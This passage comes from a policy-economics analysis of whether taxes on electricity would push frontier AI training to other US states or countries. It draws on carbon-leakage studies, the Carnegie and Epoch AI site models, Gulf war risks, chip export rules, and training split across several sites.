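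Companies with high profits are likely to respond less to a tax. If a gigawatt of computing brings in $10 billion a year, the low figure used earlier for Anthropic, Epoch AI's site has $1.5 billion left after its own costs. Virginia's tax would take about 5 percent of that $1.5 billion. The developer still has to pay its researchers out of the rest, but it would have little reason to give up the computing. Smaller cloud companies with thin margins are more likely to cancel a project, and an industry-wide average would hide this difference.

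Factories can also replace electricity with other fuels, which makes their electricity use more responsive to price than a data center's. Chips run only on electricity, though a company can generate its own. The German surcharge didn't apply to power that plants generated for their own use, and newly exempt plants bought 3.7 percent more electricity but used only 2.8 percent more in total. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it is consistent with some plants having generated power partly to avoid the surcharge. The Salinas bill would remove this incentive because it covers on-site power.

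The French employment figures can be used to roughly check the earlier estimates for data centers. If computing responded to the price of power as French factory jobs responded to the price of energy, Virginia's tax would reduce computing by 1.0 percent at first and 1.6 percent within a few years. The earlier calculation gave 1.0 to 1.8 percent for elasticities of 1.1 to 2. Jobs are an imperfect measure of output, because a factory can hire people to do work that used to take energy, and the close match is partly luck. The check also works only for small taxes. French energy prices rose by about 50 percent over the whole period Marin and Vona studied, while a tax of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would raise the price of a data center's power by 120 percent at once.

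## How much industry moves when one place taxes energy or carbon?

Taxes on energy and carbon have so far moved little industry from one country to another. Economic models typically predict that 5 to 25 percent of the emissions a country cuts will reappear abroad, and most studies of Europe's carbon market find no such shift. But carbon was cheap in the years those studies cover, and most of the factories already existed. Energy prices matter more when a company is choosing where to invest, especially if the options are neighboring places in the same country. Frontier training would be easy to move, but electricity is such a small part of its cost that a modest tax gives companies little reason to move it.

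### How emissions move

Economists call this shift carbon leakage, and they calculate its rate from tons of emissions rather than megawatts of data centers. A taxed steelmaker can produce more at its foreign mills or build its next mill abroad. If it stays and raises its prices, it can lose customers to foreign rivals that don't pay the tax. And if a tax leads a large economy to burn less coal and gas, the world price of those fuels falls and people elsewhere burn more.

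The same things can happen with AI. A company can put its next data center in an untaxed state, or it can lose customers to an untaxed developer with lower prices. As with fuel, the chips that a taxed company decides not to buy are available to everyone else.

Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, estimated leakage rates from energy prices in 38 countries and 21 sectors between 2005 and 2015. When energy became 1 percent more expensive, a country's emissions fell by 0.523 percent and the carbon released in making its exports fell by 0.321 percent. The carbon released in making its imports rose by 0.016 percent, which could be chance. If a country emits Y tons, of which X go into exports, and its imports account for M tons abroad, the leakage rate is

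L = (0.321 X + 0.016 M) / (0.523 Y)

The United States emits 2,767 million tons of carbon a year (Y). Its exports contain 259 million tons (X) and its imports 999 million (M). A 10 percent rise in energy prices would cut domestic emissions by 145 million tons. The carbon in exports would fall by 8.3 million tons, and the carbon in imports would rise by 1.6 million. If foreign customers kept buying as much as before, factories abroad would emit 9.9 million tons more to supply the difference. That is 7 percent of the domestic cut, which is the leakage rate.

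Leakage rates are much higher in small countries that trade a lot. Luxembourg's is 44 percent, compared with an average of 25 percent across countries. Germany's is 22 percent, but the rate for 15 western European countries together is 15 percent, because a factory that moves from one of them to another no longer counts as leakage. A tax in a single American state should therefore cause more leakage than a national one, because a state is a small economy with no trade barriers around it. Misch and Wingender leave out the effect of cheaper fuel, so the true rates could be higher.

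### Forecasts from models

Most forecasts come from computer models that simulate the economy with and without a climate policy and compare emissions abroad. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 estimates from 25 such studies. Without a charge on imports, the estimated leakage rate averaged 14 percent and ranged from 2 to 41 percent.

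The leakage rate falls as more countries take part. If Europe alone cut its emissions by 20 percent, the combined results imply a leakage rate of 17 percent, with a margin of error from 7 to 27 percent. If most other rich countries and China joined, the rate would be 10 percent. Results differ across models on whether a stricter target raises the rate. In one study, the rate rises from 15 to 21 percent as Europe's target goes from a 10 percent cut to a 30 percent cut. In another, it falls from 32 to 27 percent.

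Models of the whole economy give leakage rates about 6 percentage points higher than models of single industries. Branger and Quirion suggest that this is because most single-industry models leave out the effect of cheaper fuel, which other researchers consider the main cause of leakage. But the single-industry models predict larger losses for energy-intensive producers, at 8 to 15 percent of output compared with 0 to 4 percent in the whole-economy models. Much of that loss comes from customers buying less steel or cement altogether, which isn't leakage because producers elsewhere don't replace the lost output.

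For AI, the counterpart of cheaper fuel could be very large, because chipmakers can't quickly change how much they produce. Suppose a country with a share s of the world's demand for chips introduces a small electricity tax. If demand has the same price elasticity η everywhere and the elasticity of supply is e, the leakage rate through the chip market alone is

L = (1 − s)η / (e + (1 − s)η)

If the taxed country accounts for half of world demand, η is 2 and e is 0.5, the leakage rate is 67 percent. If chipmakers can't change their output, the rate is 100 percent, because every chip a taxed company gives up goes to an untaxed one. If they can adjust easily, with an e of 5, it falls to 17 percent. Buyers elsewhere would still need power and buildings for the extra chips, so a shortage of grid connections could lower the rate for a while, and they might not use the chips for frontier training.

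### Europe's carbon market

The European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, limits the emissions of more than 12,000 power stations and factories in 31 countries. Owners must hand in a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide their plants release, and they can trade permits. If this drove production abroad, Europe should have imported more of the goods that take the most carbon to make.

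Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked in trade data for evidence that the EU's carbon price had increased imports and found none. In their preliminary results, the cost of carbon ranged from 0.1 to 50 percent of a product's price. Even across that range, they found no link between the cost of carbon and import growth.

Multinational companies should find it easiest to move production, because they already have plants in several countries. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, studied the regional emissions reported by 1,122 multinationals, 261 of which had plants covered by the EU's emissions trading system. If those 261 companies had moved production out of Europe, Europe's share of their emissions should have fallen faster than at the other companies.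 It did not, and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculate that at most about 14 percent of the emissions cut in Europe between 2008 and 2014 could have moved elsewhere within the same company.

Their results in tons of emissions are less reassuring. The covered companies cut their European emissions by about 9 percent relative to the others, but their emissions outside Europe rose enough to offset 6 to 21 percent of that cut, depending on which companies the comparison includes. The rise could be due to chance, but a leakage rate of 50 percent is also within the margin of error. Comparing emissions within companies also misses any orders that went to foreign rivals.

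Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, matched French manufacturers in the EU's emissions trading system with similar ones outside it. The covered firms cut their emissions by 14 percent in the first three years and 16 percent in the next five, with no detectable loss of output or jobs. They invested in cleaner equipment, which probably also lowered their running costs. They didn't import more of their inputs or buy more electricity in place of burning fuel.

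Investment in Europe held up too. *Multinational corporations and the EU Emissions Trading System* (aus dem Moore, Grosskurth and Themann, 2019) estimates that the system increased the fixed assets of covered manufacturers by 12.1 percent on average, but by only 2.1 percent in one group of multinationals. Companies that could easily build elsewhere may have put some of their new equipment outside Europe.

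### Why Europe saw so little leakage

Carbon permits were cheap during the period that Colmer and colleagues studied, peaking at about €30 per ton in 2008 and later costing between €8 and €15. The IMF staff's calculation implies an emissions rate of 0.38 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of electricity. At that rate, €30 per ton is equivalent to 1.1 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, and €8 to €15 to 0.3 to 0.6 cents. These studies are therefore fairly good evidence about a tax the size of Virginia's, but not about a tax of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

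Manufacturers also received most of their permits free. Suppose a factory emits 100,000 tons a year and gets 90,000 free permits. At €15 each, it spends €150,000 on the other 10,000. Cutting a ton still saves it €15, because it can buy one fewer permit or sell a spare one, so the free permits don't weaken its incentive to install cleaner equipment. But if it loses its free permits when it closes, moving abroad saves it only €150,000 a year instead of €1.5 million. An electricity tax without exemptions gives companies no such reason to stay, because moving abroad saves them the whole tax.

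The studies also end within ten years of the system's start, and a company rarely abandons a working cement kiln that soon. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a survey of about 800 manufacturers in six countries, in which covered firms were more likely than others to say they would consider shrinking their European operations by up to 10 percent in response to future carbon prices. These answers may partly be lobbying, but they suggest that higher prices could have a larger effect. Känzig, Marenz and Olbert do report, in *Carbon leakage to developing countries*, that some multinationals shifted emissions and economic activity to their operations in developing countries.

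Carbon leakage can also be low when most of the lost production moves abroad. Suppose a tax leads a country's factories to cut their emissions by 100 tons, 90 by using cleaner equipment and 10 by producing less. If foreign factories with similar equipment take over all the lost production, carbon leakage is only 10 percent, even though 100 percent of the lost production has moved. For someone who wants to limit the world's AI compute, only the lost production matters, because more efficient cooling in the taxed place doesn't reduce compute. In the French case, output hardly changed, so there was little production to move.

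### Leakage under the Kyoto Protocol

The best-known evidence of leakage comes from the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that set emission limits for most rich countries. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), Aichele and Felbermayr compared trade between countries with and without limits. They found that accepting a limit increased the carbon emitted in making a country's imports from countries without limits by about 8 percent, and the carbon emitted per unit of those imports by about 3 percent. They combined this with an earlier estimate of how much the treaty cut emissions at home to calculate a leakage rate of around 40 percent.

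Misch and Wingender describe these results as controversial. The treaty set emission limits for governments but didn't charge individual factories, so it isn't clear why it would have led companies to import more. It also applied to whole countries, so economists can't compare affected and unaffected industries within one country to rule out other causes. Another possible cause is China's entry into the World Trade Organization in December 2001, shortly before many governments ratified the treaty. China had no emission limit under the treaty, and its exports grew rapidly.

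A later study, *The effects of the Kyoto Protocol on the carbon trade balance*, showed that Aichele and Felbermayr's method gives quite different results depending on how it treats Eastern Europe. The study estimated leakage at slightly above 4 percent of the carbon in trade. This isn't directly comparable with the 40 percent, which is a share of the emissions countries cut at home.

Energy prices provide a better test than Kyoto or the European permits, because they have varied much more than carbon prices and differ between industries. Misch and Wingender use them to derive an average leakage rate of 25 percent, which is more plausible than zero or 40 percent. However, that rate describes factories that could save a lot of energy without producing less.

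### Where companies invest

AI companies are building most of their capacity now, so evidence on new investment is more relevant than evidence on existing factories. Saussay and Sato's *The impact of energy prices on industrial investment location* (2024) uses company takeovers to study where manufacturers invest. When the gap in energy prices between two countries widened by 10 percent, cross-border acquisitions rose by 3.2 percent.

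Saussay and Sato use data on more than 70,000 deals between 1995 and 2014, about 22,000 of which crossed a border. They treat each deal as a choice among possible targets in many countries and industries. A country with cheap energy may also have low wages or a weak currency, so they compare industries within the same country and year. For example, steelmakers and food companies in one country have the same exchange rate, but they use different fuels and pay different energy prices.

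The effect was larger than average when companies in rich countries bought companies in emerging economies. For these purchases, a 10 percent wider energy price gap led to about 5 percent more deals. The estimates for buyers based in emerging economies are larger still but less precise, because those buyers made only about a tenth of the deals. Between rich countries, energy prices mattered mainly for industries that spent more than 4 percent of their value added on energy. In those industries, the same change in the gap led to a little over 3 percent more deals. Epoch AI's 1-gigawatt site spends about 7.5 percent of its value added on electricity, so it belongs in that group.

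If AI companies responded in the same way to a national US tax at Virginia's rate, which makes power 13 percent more expensive, they would invest about 4 percent more in other rich countries and about 6 percent more in emerging economies. With a tax of 10 cents, they would invest roughly 30 and 50 percent more, but that price difference is far too large for these estimates to be reliable.

A 4 percent increase in foreign deals doesn't mean that 4 percent of the industry leaves, because most deals in the data took place within one country and the count gives a small workshop the same weight as a steel mill. Buying an existing plant also adds no capacity, whereas building a data center does. Saussay and Sato simulated a carbon price of $50 per ton in only some countries and found a small effect on cross-border investment. That price equals about 1.9 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity that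 emits 0.38 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues summarize two studies of companies' investment abroad under Europe's carbon market. Italian companies covered by the market opened slightly more foreign subsidiaries, and production at their existing ones grew by more. Covered German companies also invested more abroad, but the increase was concentrated among a few with relatively little money tied up in equipment. AI data centers, by contrast, have tens of billions of dollars of equipment per gigawatt. That equipment keeps a finished site in place, but a company that hasn't yet bought its servers can still build elsewhere.

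### Moves within a country

A company can move to the next county more easily than abroad because it can keep its workers, suppliers and customers. Energy-intensive industries in the United States cluster in counties where electricity is cheap, according to *Do local energy prices and regulation affect the geographic concentration of employment?* (Kahn and Mansur, 2013).

In an earlier version of the study, Kahn and Mansur compared neighboring counties in the same metropolitan area, using data on 21 manufacturing industries from 1998 to 2006. Neighboring counties share a labor market and a climate, but some buy power from different utilities. If electricity prices affect where factories go, the county with cheaper power should have more jobs in industries that use a lot of it, and the difference should be smaller in industries that use little. Comparing industries this way controls for some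 counties being better for business in general.

The price differences in their data are similar in size to the taxes now under discussion. The typical gap between neighboring counties with different utilities was about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, close to Virginia's 1.1 cents. In 5 percent of these pairs, the gap was more than 9 cents. A 9-cent difference equals about 7 percent of revenue for a company in an electricity-intensive industry, and it would add 7.5 percent to the yearly cost of Epoch AI's site. An AI data center is therefore about as sensitive to electricity prices as the industries that cluster where power is cheap.

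But these clusters formed over decades, and the price gaps between utilities are long-lasting. Kahn and Mansur cite a study by Olivier Deschênes that followed states over time and found no clear link between changes in electricity prices and changes in manufacturing jobs. Comparing neighboring counties also can't show how much production the country lost. If a factory moves ten miles to save on power, one county gains what the other loses, and the leakage rate is 100 percent.

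California's carbon market began charging large emitters in 2013. Bartram, Hou and Kim found in 2022 that companies short of money responded by moving output and emissions from California to similar plants with spare capacity that they already owned in other states. Companies that could borrow easily didn't do this, perhaps because they could afford to invest in cleaner equipment instead.

Power plants can respond even faster. Several northeastern states have charged them for carbon since 2009 through the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, and early permits cost only a few dollars per ton. Fell and Maniloff found in 2018 that coal plants in these states ran less and gas plants in nearby states ran more. A permit price of $3 per ton costs a coal plant about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly a tenth of what it spends on fuel. That was enough to move production because the power lines already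 existed, customers can't tell one kilowatt-hour from another, and the gas plants had spare capacity. The shift still reduced emissions overall, since gas releases about half as much carbon dioxide as coal for the same electricity.

### Aluminum

Aluminum smelting is the standard example of an industry that goes where electricity is cheap. A smelter runs a strong current through the ore to separate out the metal, which takes about 14,000 kilowatt-hours per ton of aluminum. At the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in Epoch AI's model, the power for one ton would cost $1,170, and Virginia's tax would add $154.

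Electricity typically makes up about a third of the cost of smelting aluminum. A 13 percent rise in the price of electricity therefore raises the total cost by more than 4 percent, compared with 0.9 percent for an AI data center. Aluminum sells at a world price, so a smelter can't pass the increase on to its customers.

Iceland has no aluminum ore and little demand for the metal, but companies smelt imported refined ore there and export the aluminum because hydroelectric and geothermal power are cheap. Hydroelectric power also attracted smelters to Norway and Quebec. The United States had more than 30 smelters around 1980 and a handful by the mid-2020s. Expensive power and the rapid growth of subsidized smelting in China were among the main causes.

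Even in the aluminum industry, a 2013 study cited by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no sign that Europe's carbon market had increased imports in its early years. Many smelters had bought their power years in advance under long-term contracts, so they didn't pay the higher price of electricity until later. Companies are also slow to move production because smelters are expensive to build and to restart. The industry moved largely by building new smelters where power was cheap and, over several decades, closing old ones where it was expensive.

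### How easily frontier training could move

The table compares frontier training with the features that made other industries likely to move. The costs are those of Epoch AI's 1-gigawatt site.

| Feature that favors moving | Frontier training | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity is a large part of the cost | 7%, compared with about a third for aluminum | Weakly |
| The product is cheap to transport | Developers can send a finished model over the internet for almost nothing | Strongly |
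| Much of the capacity is new | About 62% of compute may be less than a year old | Strongly |
| The company already has sites elsewhere | The largest cloud companies do | Strongly |
| Those sites have room to spare | Little, while chips and grid connections are scarce | Weakly |
| Waiting for another site costs little | Idle servers cost about $22 million a day | No |
| Profits are too thin to absorb the tax | Only at some smaller cloud companies | Weakly |

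Frontier training would be easier to move than aluminum smelting in most respects, but the tax gives companies much less reason to move it. Virginia's rate would cost the site $78 million a year, or about $390 million over five years. If moving the servers left them idle for more than 18 days, the company would lose more than it saved in those five years. The company is therefore unlikely to move a running data center, and it has too few idle chips elsewhere to shift much of its training to other sites.

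A company that is still choosing a site has no moving costs. If two sites offer the same price for power and can open on the same day, a tax of $78 million a year is a good reason to pick the untaxed one. But if the company has already bought its servers and the untaxed site opens a month later, the delay costs more than eight years of tax. So a small tax will decide the location only when the sites are otherwise very similar.

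Even a few such decisions can produce a high leakage rate, because a small tax barely reduces total computing. Suppose a company was planning 1,000 megawatts of new data centers in Virginia and the tax leads it to put 50 of them in Ohio. If the elasticity of demand for compute is 2, the higher cost also leads it to cut the remaining 950 megawatts by 1.8 percent, or 17 megawatts. Virginia ends up with 67 megawatts less than planned and Ohio with 50 more, so the leakage rate is 75 percent.

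## Where else could frontier AI be trained?

Developers could train frontier AI almost anywhere with enough power and legal access to chips. But building in another country to avoid a small electricity tax would rarely save money. Opening the new site five weeks later than the taxed one would cost about as much as Virginia's tax over the site's whole life. Moving to another US state is easier, and many companies already have other reasons to do it. A national tax would have to reach roughly 9 cents per kilowatt-hour before Canada, Finland and India became more profitable places to build than the United States.

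### Why training can move

Unlike a steel mill, which needs a port or a railway for its ore and steel, a training site can receive its data and send out the finished model over a network, though it still needs deliveries of servers. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters and was trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* That many tokens take up about 120 terabytes as plain text, and the model takes up about 4. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could deliver the text in under three hours and send back the model in about five minutes.

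Training also doesn't have users waiting for answers, as inference does. Inference works best near users and good fiber networks, according to McKinsey's *Colocation data centers*. In its comparison of five places, buildings, power and cooling cost almost twice as much in London as in eastern China, yet companies keep building in London. Distance matters less for chatbots than for many other services, though, because a signal crosses 10,000 kilometers of fiber in 50 milliseconds, which adds little to the wait if the answer takes several seconds to generate.

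### What holds it in place

The main obstacle is getting power quickly. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modeled a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They estimate that a typical US project takes 24 months from approval to first operation, the average of 18 months for sites that start on their own gas turbines and 30 months for sites that wait for the grid. Their estimates are 34 months for the United Kingdom, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. These are judgments, based on only a few projects in most countries, so the ranking of countries is more reliable than the number of months.

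Equipment and skilled workers are scarce too. McKinsey reports that lead times for generators, chillers and transformers have more than doubled since 2019. A country without an established data center industry has to bring in engineers and construction managers who have built large sites.

Lenders and utilities make moving harder for younger companies. A debt-funded project often has to secure the money in advance, so a delay adds interest and can make the deal collapse. Utilities worry that a developer such as OpenAI could go bankrupt and leave them with power lines that nobody needs. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on larger companies to build their data centers. To move its training, such a developer has to find a partner that will build in the new place.

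A developer also has to protect the finished model from thieves, who could copy it as easily as the developer can send it abroad. Governments also want models protected. According to the news site Transformer, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reportedly discussed building data centers with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and turned to American sites after officials in Washington objected.

### The price gap that would repay a move

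The Carnegie model makes it possible to express a delay as a difference in electricity prices. It estimates a site's life-cycle value, which is the present value of all the money the site will bring in minus all its costs. For a 100-megawatt US site, this is roughly $10 billion. Power costs 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and doubling that price would lower the value by $441 million. If a delay lowers the value by D million dollars, the price gap that makes up for it is

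gap = 7.5 cents × D / 441

A one-year delay costs $543 million, so a site that opens a year later would need power 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper to make up the loss. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider the economics similar at 1 gigawatt, since most costs grow in proportion to the amount of computing equipment. The table therefore multiplies their loss estimates by ten.

| Extra time to open a 1-gigawatt site | Loss in life-cycle value | Price gap that repays it |
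|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $1.8 billion | 3.0 cents |
| 6 months | $3.5 billion | 6.0 cents |
| 1 year | $5.4 billion | 9.2 cents |
| 18 months | $8.8 billion | 14.9 cents |

By the same method, Virginia's tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour would lower the value of a 1-gigawatt site by about $650 million, as much as a 33-day delay would. Losing the tax breaks that US states typically offer data centers would cost $3.4 billion, equivalent to a tax of 5.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Virginia kept its tax exemption for equipment when it introduced the electricity tax, so a company that left for a state without such an exemption could lose about five times what it saved.

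These price gaps depend on computing being very profitable. The model assumes that one of Nvidia's GB200 chips earns $10 an hour at first, so every lost month is expensive. If chip rents fell sharply, a delay would cost less and a smaller price gap would make up for it. The model also counts money by the year, so its estimates for short delays are rough.

### Other states and friendly countries

The table compares the main destinations for an American company. The times are Carnegie's estimates, except Malaysia's, which is the International Energy Agency's estimate of the wait for a grid connection.

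| Destination | Time to open | Power and climate | US license to export chips there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other US states | About 24 months | 7.5 cents | Not needed |
| Canada | 2 to 3 years | Cheap power, cool climate | Not needed |
| Finland | 2 to 3 years | Cheap power, cool climate | Not needed |
| UAE | 22 months, leaving out the war | 5 to 7 cents, hot climate | Needed |
| Malaysia | Under 3 years | Hot climate | Not needed if the exporter reports the sale |

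A company in Virginia may be able to build faster in another state, as well as avoid the tax. Grid connections take up to seven years in Northern Virginia, compared with one to three years nationally. In Abilene, Texas, OpenAI's Stargate project got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. Virginia's tax therefore encourages a move companies were already making, so it will be hard to tell how many left because of it. A tax in Texas would probably drive away fewer sites, because companies go there to build quickly.

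A national tax would remove this option. Leaving out the effects of the war with Iran, Carnegie ranks the United States second of the ten countries, behind the UAE. A one-year delay at US sites would drop it to fifth, behind Finland, India and Canada as well. A tax of 9.2 cents, compared with the 1 cent now before Congress, would reduce the value of a US site as much as that delay, so it should have the same effect on the ranking.

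Even if companies wanted to leave, the most attractive countries could not quickly host many of them. Northern Sweden has cheap, low-carbon power, and the French AI developer Mistral is investing in data centers in the country. But McKinsey puts the 2025 capacity of large data centers at 0.8 gigawatts in Sweden, compared with 36 in the United States, so a single 1-gigawatt site would more than double Sweden's total. Finland approves different permits in parallel and has plenty of wind power, but its transmission lines are a bottleneck.

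Larger European economies have more room in theory, but conditions for data centers are worse. British industry pays about three times the US price for power. A German site would open 18 months later than an American one, so a US tax would have to be about 15 cents just to offset the delay.

In Southeast Asia, Singapore had 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2025 but is short of land and power, so new sites have gone across the border to Johor, Malaysia. In 2024 SemiAnalysis was tracking plans for up to 1 gigawatt there, mostly by Chinese companies. An American developer could build in Johor too, though it would spend more on cooling than in Canada or Finland.

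### The Gulf before and after the war

The Gulf states seemed the most likely place outside the United States for very large AI sites. The UAE had only 358 megawatts of data centers in operation, according to EnterpriseAM, a business news service. But OpenAI's Stargate UAE project alone was due to start with more than 1 gigawatt and eventually reach 5. Microsoft had committed $15.2 billion to the country for 2023 to 2029, according to the events company Informa Connect. Before the war, SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* forecast more than 6 gigawatts in the region by 2030.

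Cheap energy may not explain the interest in building data centers in the UAE, though it is the usual explanation. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by Amelia Michael, compares the cost of a 100-megawatt site there and in the United States. It estimates that total costs are similar and energy is cheaper in the United States, while the UAE has lower building costs and faster permits. Michael suggests that the interest may instead come from subsidies, business opportunities that come with the investment, or a wish to hedge against American delays. The estimates are provisional because nobody had yet built a site that large in the UAE, and they leave out the time it takes to connect one to the grid.

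Oxford Economics' *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale* supports the opposite conclusion, giving industrial tariffs of 5 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. Heat explains part of the disagreement. In the Carnegie model, the extra cooling in a hot climate costs $60 million over the life of a site, about 14 percent of the cost of electricity. A tariff of 7 cents is therefore equivalent to 8 cents in a cool place, which is more than the US price in the model. A tariff of 5 cents is equivalent to 5.7 cents, which is still less than the US price. Whether the UAE has an energy advantage depends on which tariff a data center gets, but the difference is a few cents per kilowatt-hour at most.

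The war that began in February 2026 added much larger costs. Iran attacked Amazon and Oracle data centers in the Gulf, disrupting Amazon's services, and its Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy Stargate UAE. The fighting also disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, where builders import materials. By one estimate, the price of war insurance rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover.

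Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a short war and a long one. In the short war, UAE projects open six months late, construction excluding computing equipment costs 10 percent more, and insurance costs 0.5 percent of the investment each year. A site there is then worth 1.7 percent less than one in the United States, whereas without the war it would be worth 3.5 percent more. In the long war, the delay is a year, the increases in construction and insurance costs double, and the UAE site is worth 7.8 percent less. A US electricity tax would have to be about 3 cents after the short war, or about 13 cents after the long one, to make sites in the two countries equally valuable.

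Insurance alone could cost more than the tax a company was trying to avoid. Foxconn puts the cost of a 1-gigawatt site at $47 billion. An annual premium of 0.5 percent would be $235 million, three times the site's yearly bill under Virginia's tax.

In April 2026 Epoch AI expected the attacks to delay or end some Gulf projects, mainly because investors would still see the region as risky after the fighting ended. It had already doubted that the Gulf would ever host more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centers. The region may matter more as a source of money. Its planned AI investments reportedly total $300 billion, and companies may build there partly to attract investment from its sovereign wealth funds. A US tax of a cent or two would have little influence on decisions to build there for that reason.

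### Chip export rules

A company that moves abroad needs a US license to take advanced chips to some countries. The US rules changed on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restores earlier license requirements for three groups of countries, which together include China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. It also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses worldwide but which the government never enforced.

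The rule adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these five countries as long as the exporter reports the transactions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). So Microsoft could move a planned site from Virginia to Malaysia without a license, but a Malaysian company would need one for the same chips.

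The rules restrict an American developer trying to avoid a tax far more in the Gulf than in Canada, the Nordic countries or Southeast Asia. The government could make leaving harder by refusing licenses or adding countries to the list, but it wrote the rules to keep chips out of China.

The rule also restricts renting chips. Until November, American export controls did not stop a data center in a third country from giving Chinese companies remote access to chips they could not import, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will give a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit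 is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips with the same rating to train V3. Data centers with such customers have 90 days to get a license.

### China as a rival

China could gain on the United States without any company moving there if a tax led American developers to buy less compute while Chinese developers carried on as before.

Chinese developers have access to cheap power. China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024. Eastern China was the cheapest location in McKinsey's comparison, which included Northern Virginia, at about $200 per megawatt-hour for the building, equipment and power together, excluding chips. But Chinese data centers generally use less advanced chips, which need more electricity for the same computing and can wipe out the saving. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* likewise finds that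 China can build data centers much more cheaply but doesn't have the overall advantage.

China has a severe shortage of AI chips. In 2025, it had about 14 percent of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, and the United States had roughly three quarters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite estimates that China made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the US in 2025, measured by computing power, and would make 1 to 2 percent as many in 2026. They think China has enough power and land to run every chip it could plausibly produce. An American electricity tax would not relieve the chip shortage. If the tax led American companies to give up some chips, export controls would keep most of them from Chinese buyers, though some could still reach China through smuggling or licensed sales.

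The tax could still shorten the American lead, which is about four months according to Epoch AI's comparison of closed and downloadable models. At an elasticity of 2, Virginia's rate applied nationally would delay American compute by at most ten days, or about a twelfth of that lead. A 10-cent tax could delay it by twelve weeks, leaving a lead of about five weeks, and a 50-cent tax could delay it by a year, which is longer than the lead.

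These are upper limits because some American training would move abroad instead of stopping, and better training methods shorten the delay in capabilities. Chinese developers also learn from American models, partly by distillation, so slower progress in the United States would slow them down too. A small tax would make little difference to the competition, but if a tax were large enough to slow frontier training noticeably, American developers could lose their lead unless China adopted something similar.

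### Splitting training between sites

A company that can't find a gigawatt of untaxed power in one place could split the training among several smaller sites. In October 2025 Epoch AI worked out how to do this for a 10-gigawatt training run, using 23 sites near existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber.

Each site would hold a copy of the model and use its own part of a large batch of training data to calculate how to adjust the model's parameters. The sites would then combine their adjustments, update their copies and start on the next batch. Epoch AI's example is a model with 72 trillion parameters, 36 times as many as Llama 4 Behemoth. To finish in 100 days, the sites would have to process each batch in about 4.8 seconds. If exchanging the adjustments took no more than a quarter of a second, training would take at most 5 percent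 longer.

The exchange time is

time = signal delay + data sent / capacity of the link

At 16 bits per parameter, the adjustments total about 1.15 million gigabits. A link of 6 million gigabits per second carries them in 0.19 seconds, and the signal takes another 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the network, so the exchange takes about 0.22 seconds. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

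Companies have already split AI training across multiple locations on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested the method on two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion to link its data centers with fiber, according to the analyst Dylan Patel in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

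Splitting a run across sites makes it easier to leave a taxed state, because sites of a few hundred megawatts are much easier to find than one of several gigawatts. It could also help spread training between the United States and Canada. Training across an ocean would be harder. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic carries 200,000 gigabits per second, so sending the adjustments for Epoch AI's model through it would take almost 6 seconds, longer than processing the batch. A smaller model would need less capacity. So would the growing part of training in which models generate text or practice tasks, because sites can do much of that work separately.

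But a small tax is a poor reason to split a training run across sites. If splitting makes training take 5 percent longer, a 1-gigawatt site loses computing worth about $425 million a year, as much as a tax of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost. The loss could be smaller, because sites can exchange some adjustments while they compute. Using several sites also requires more permits, more engineering and more connections that can fail. Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to split training only when they run out of power.

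Volunteers or small companies could also pool their chips over the ordinary internet, beyond the reach of any one government's tax. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that such training is growing about twentyfold a year and could technically work at the frontier. It concludes, however, that these projects are unlikely to gather enough compute to train a frontier model this decade.

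### Data centers in orbit

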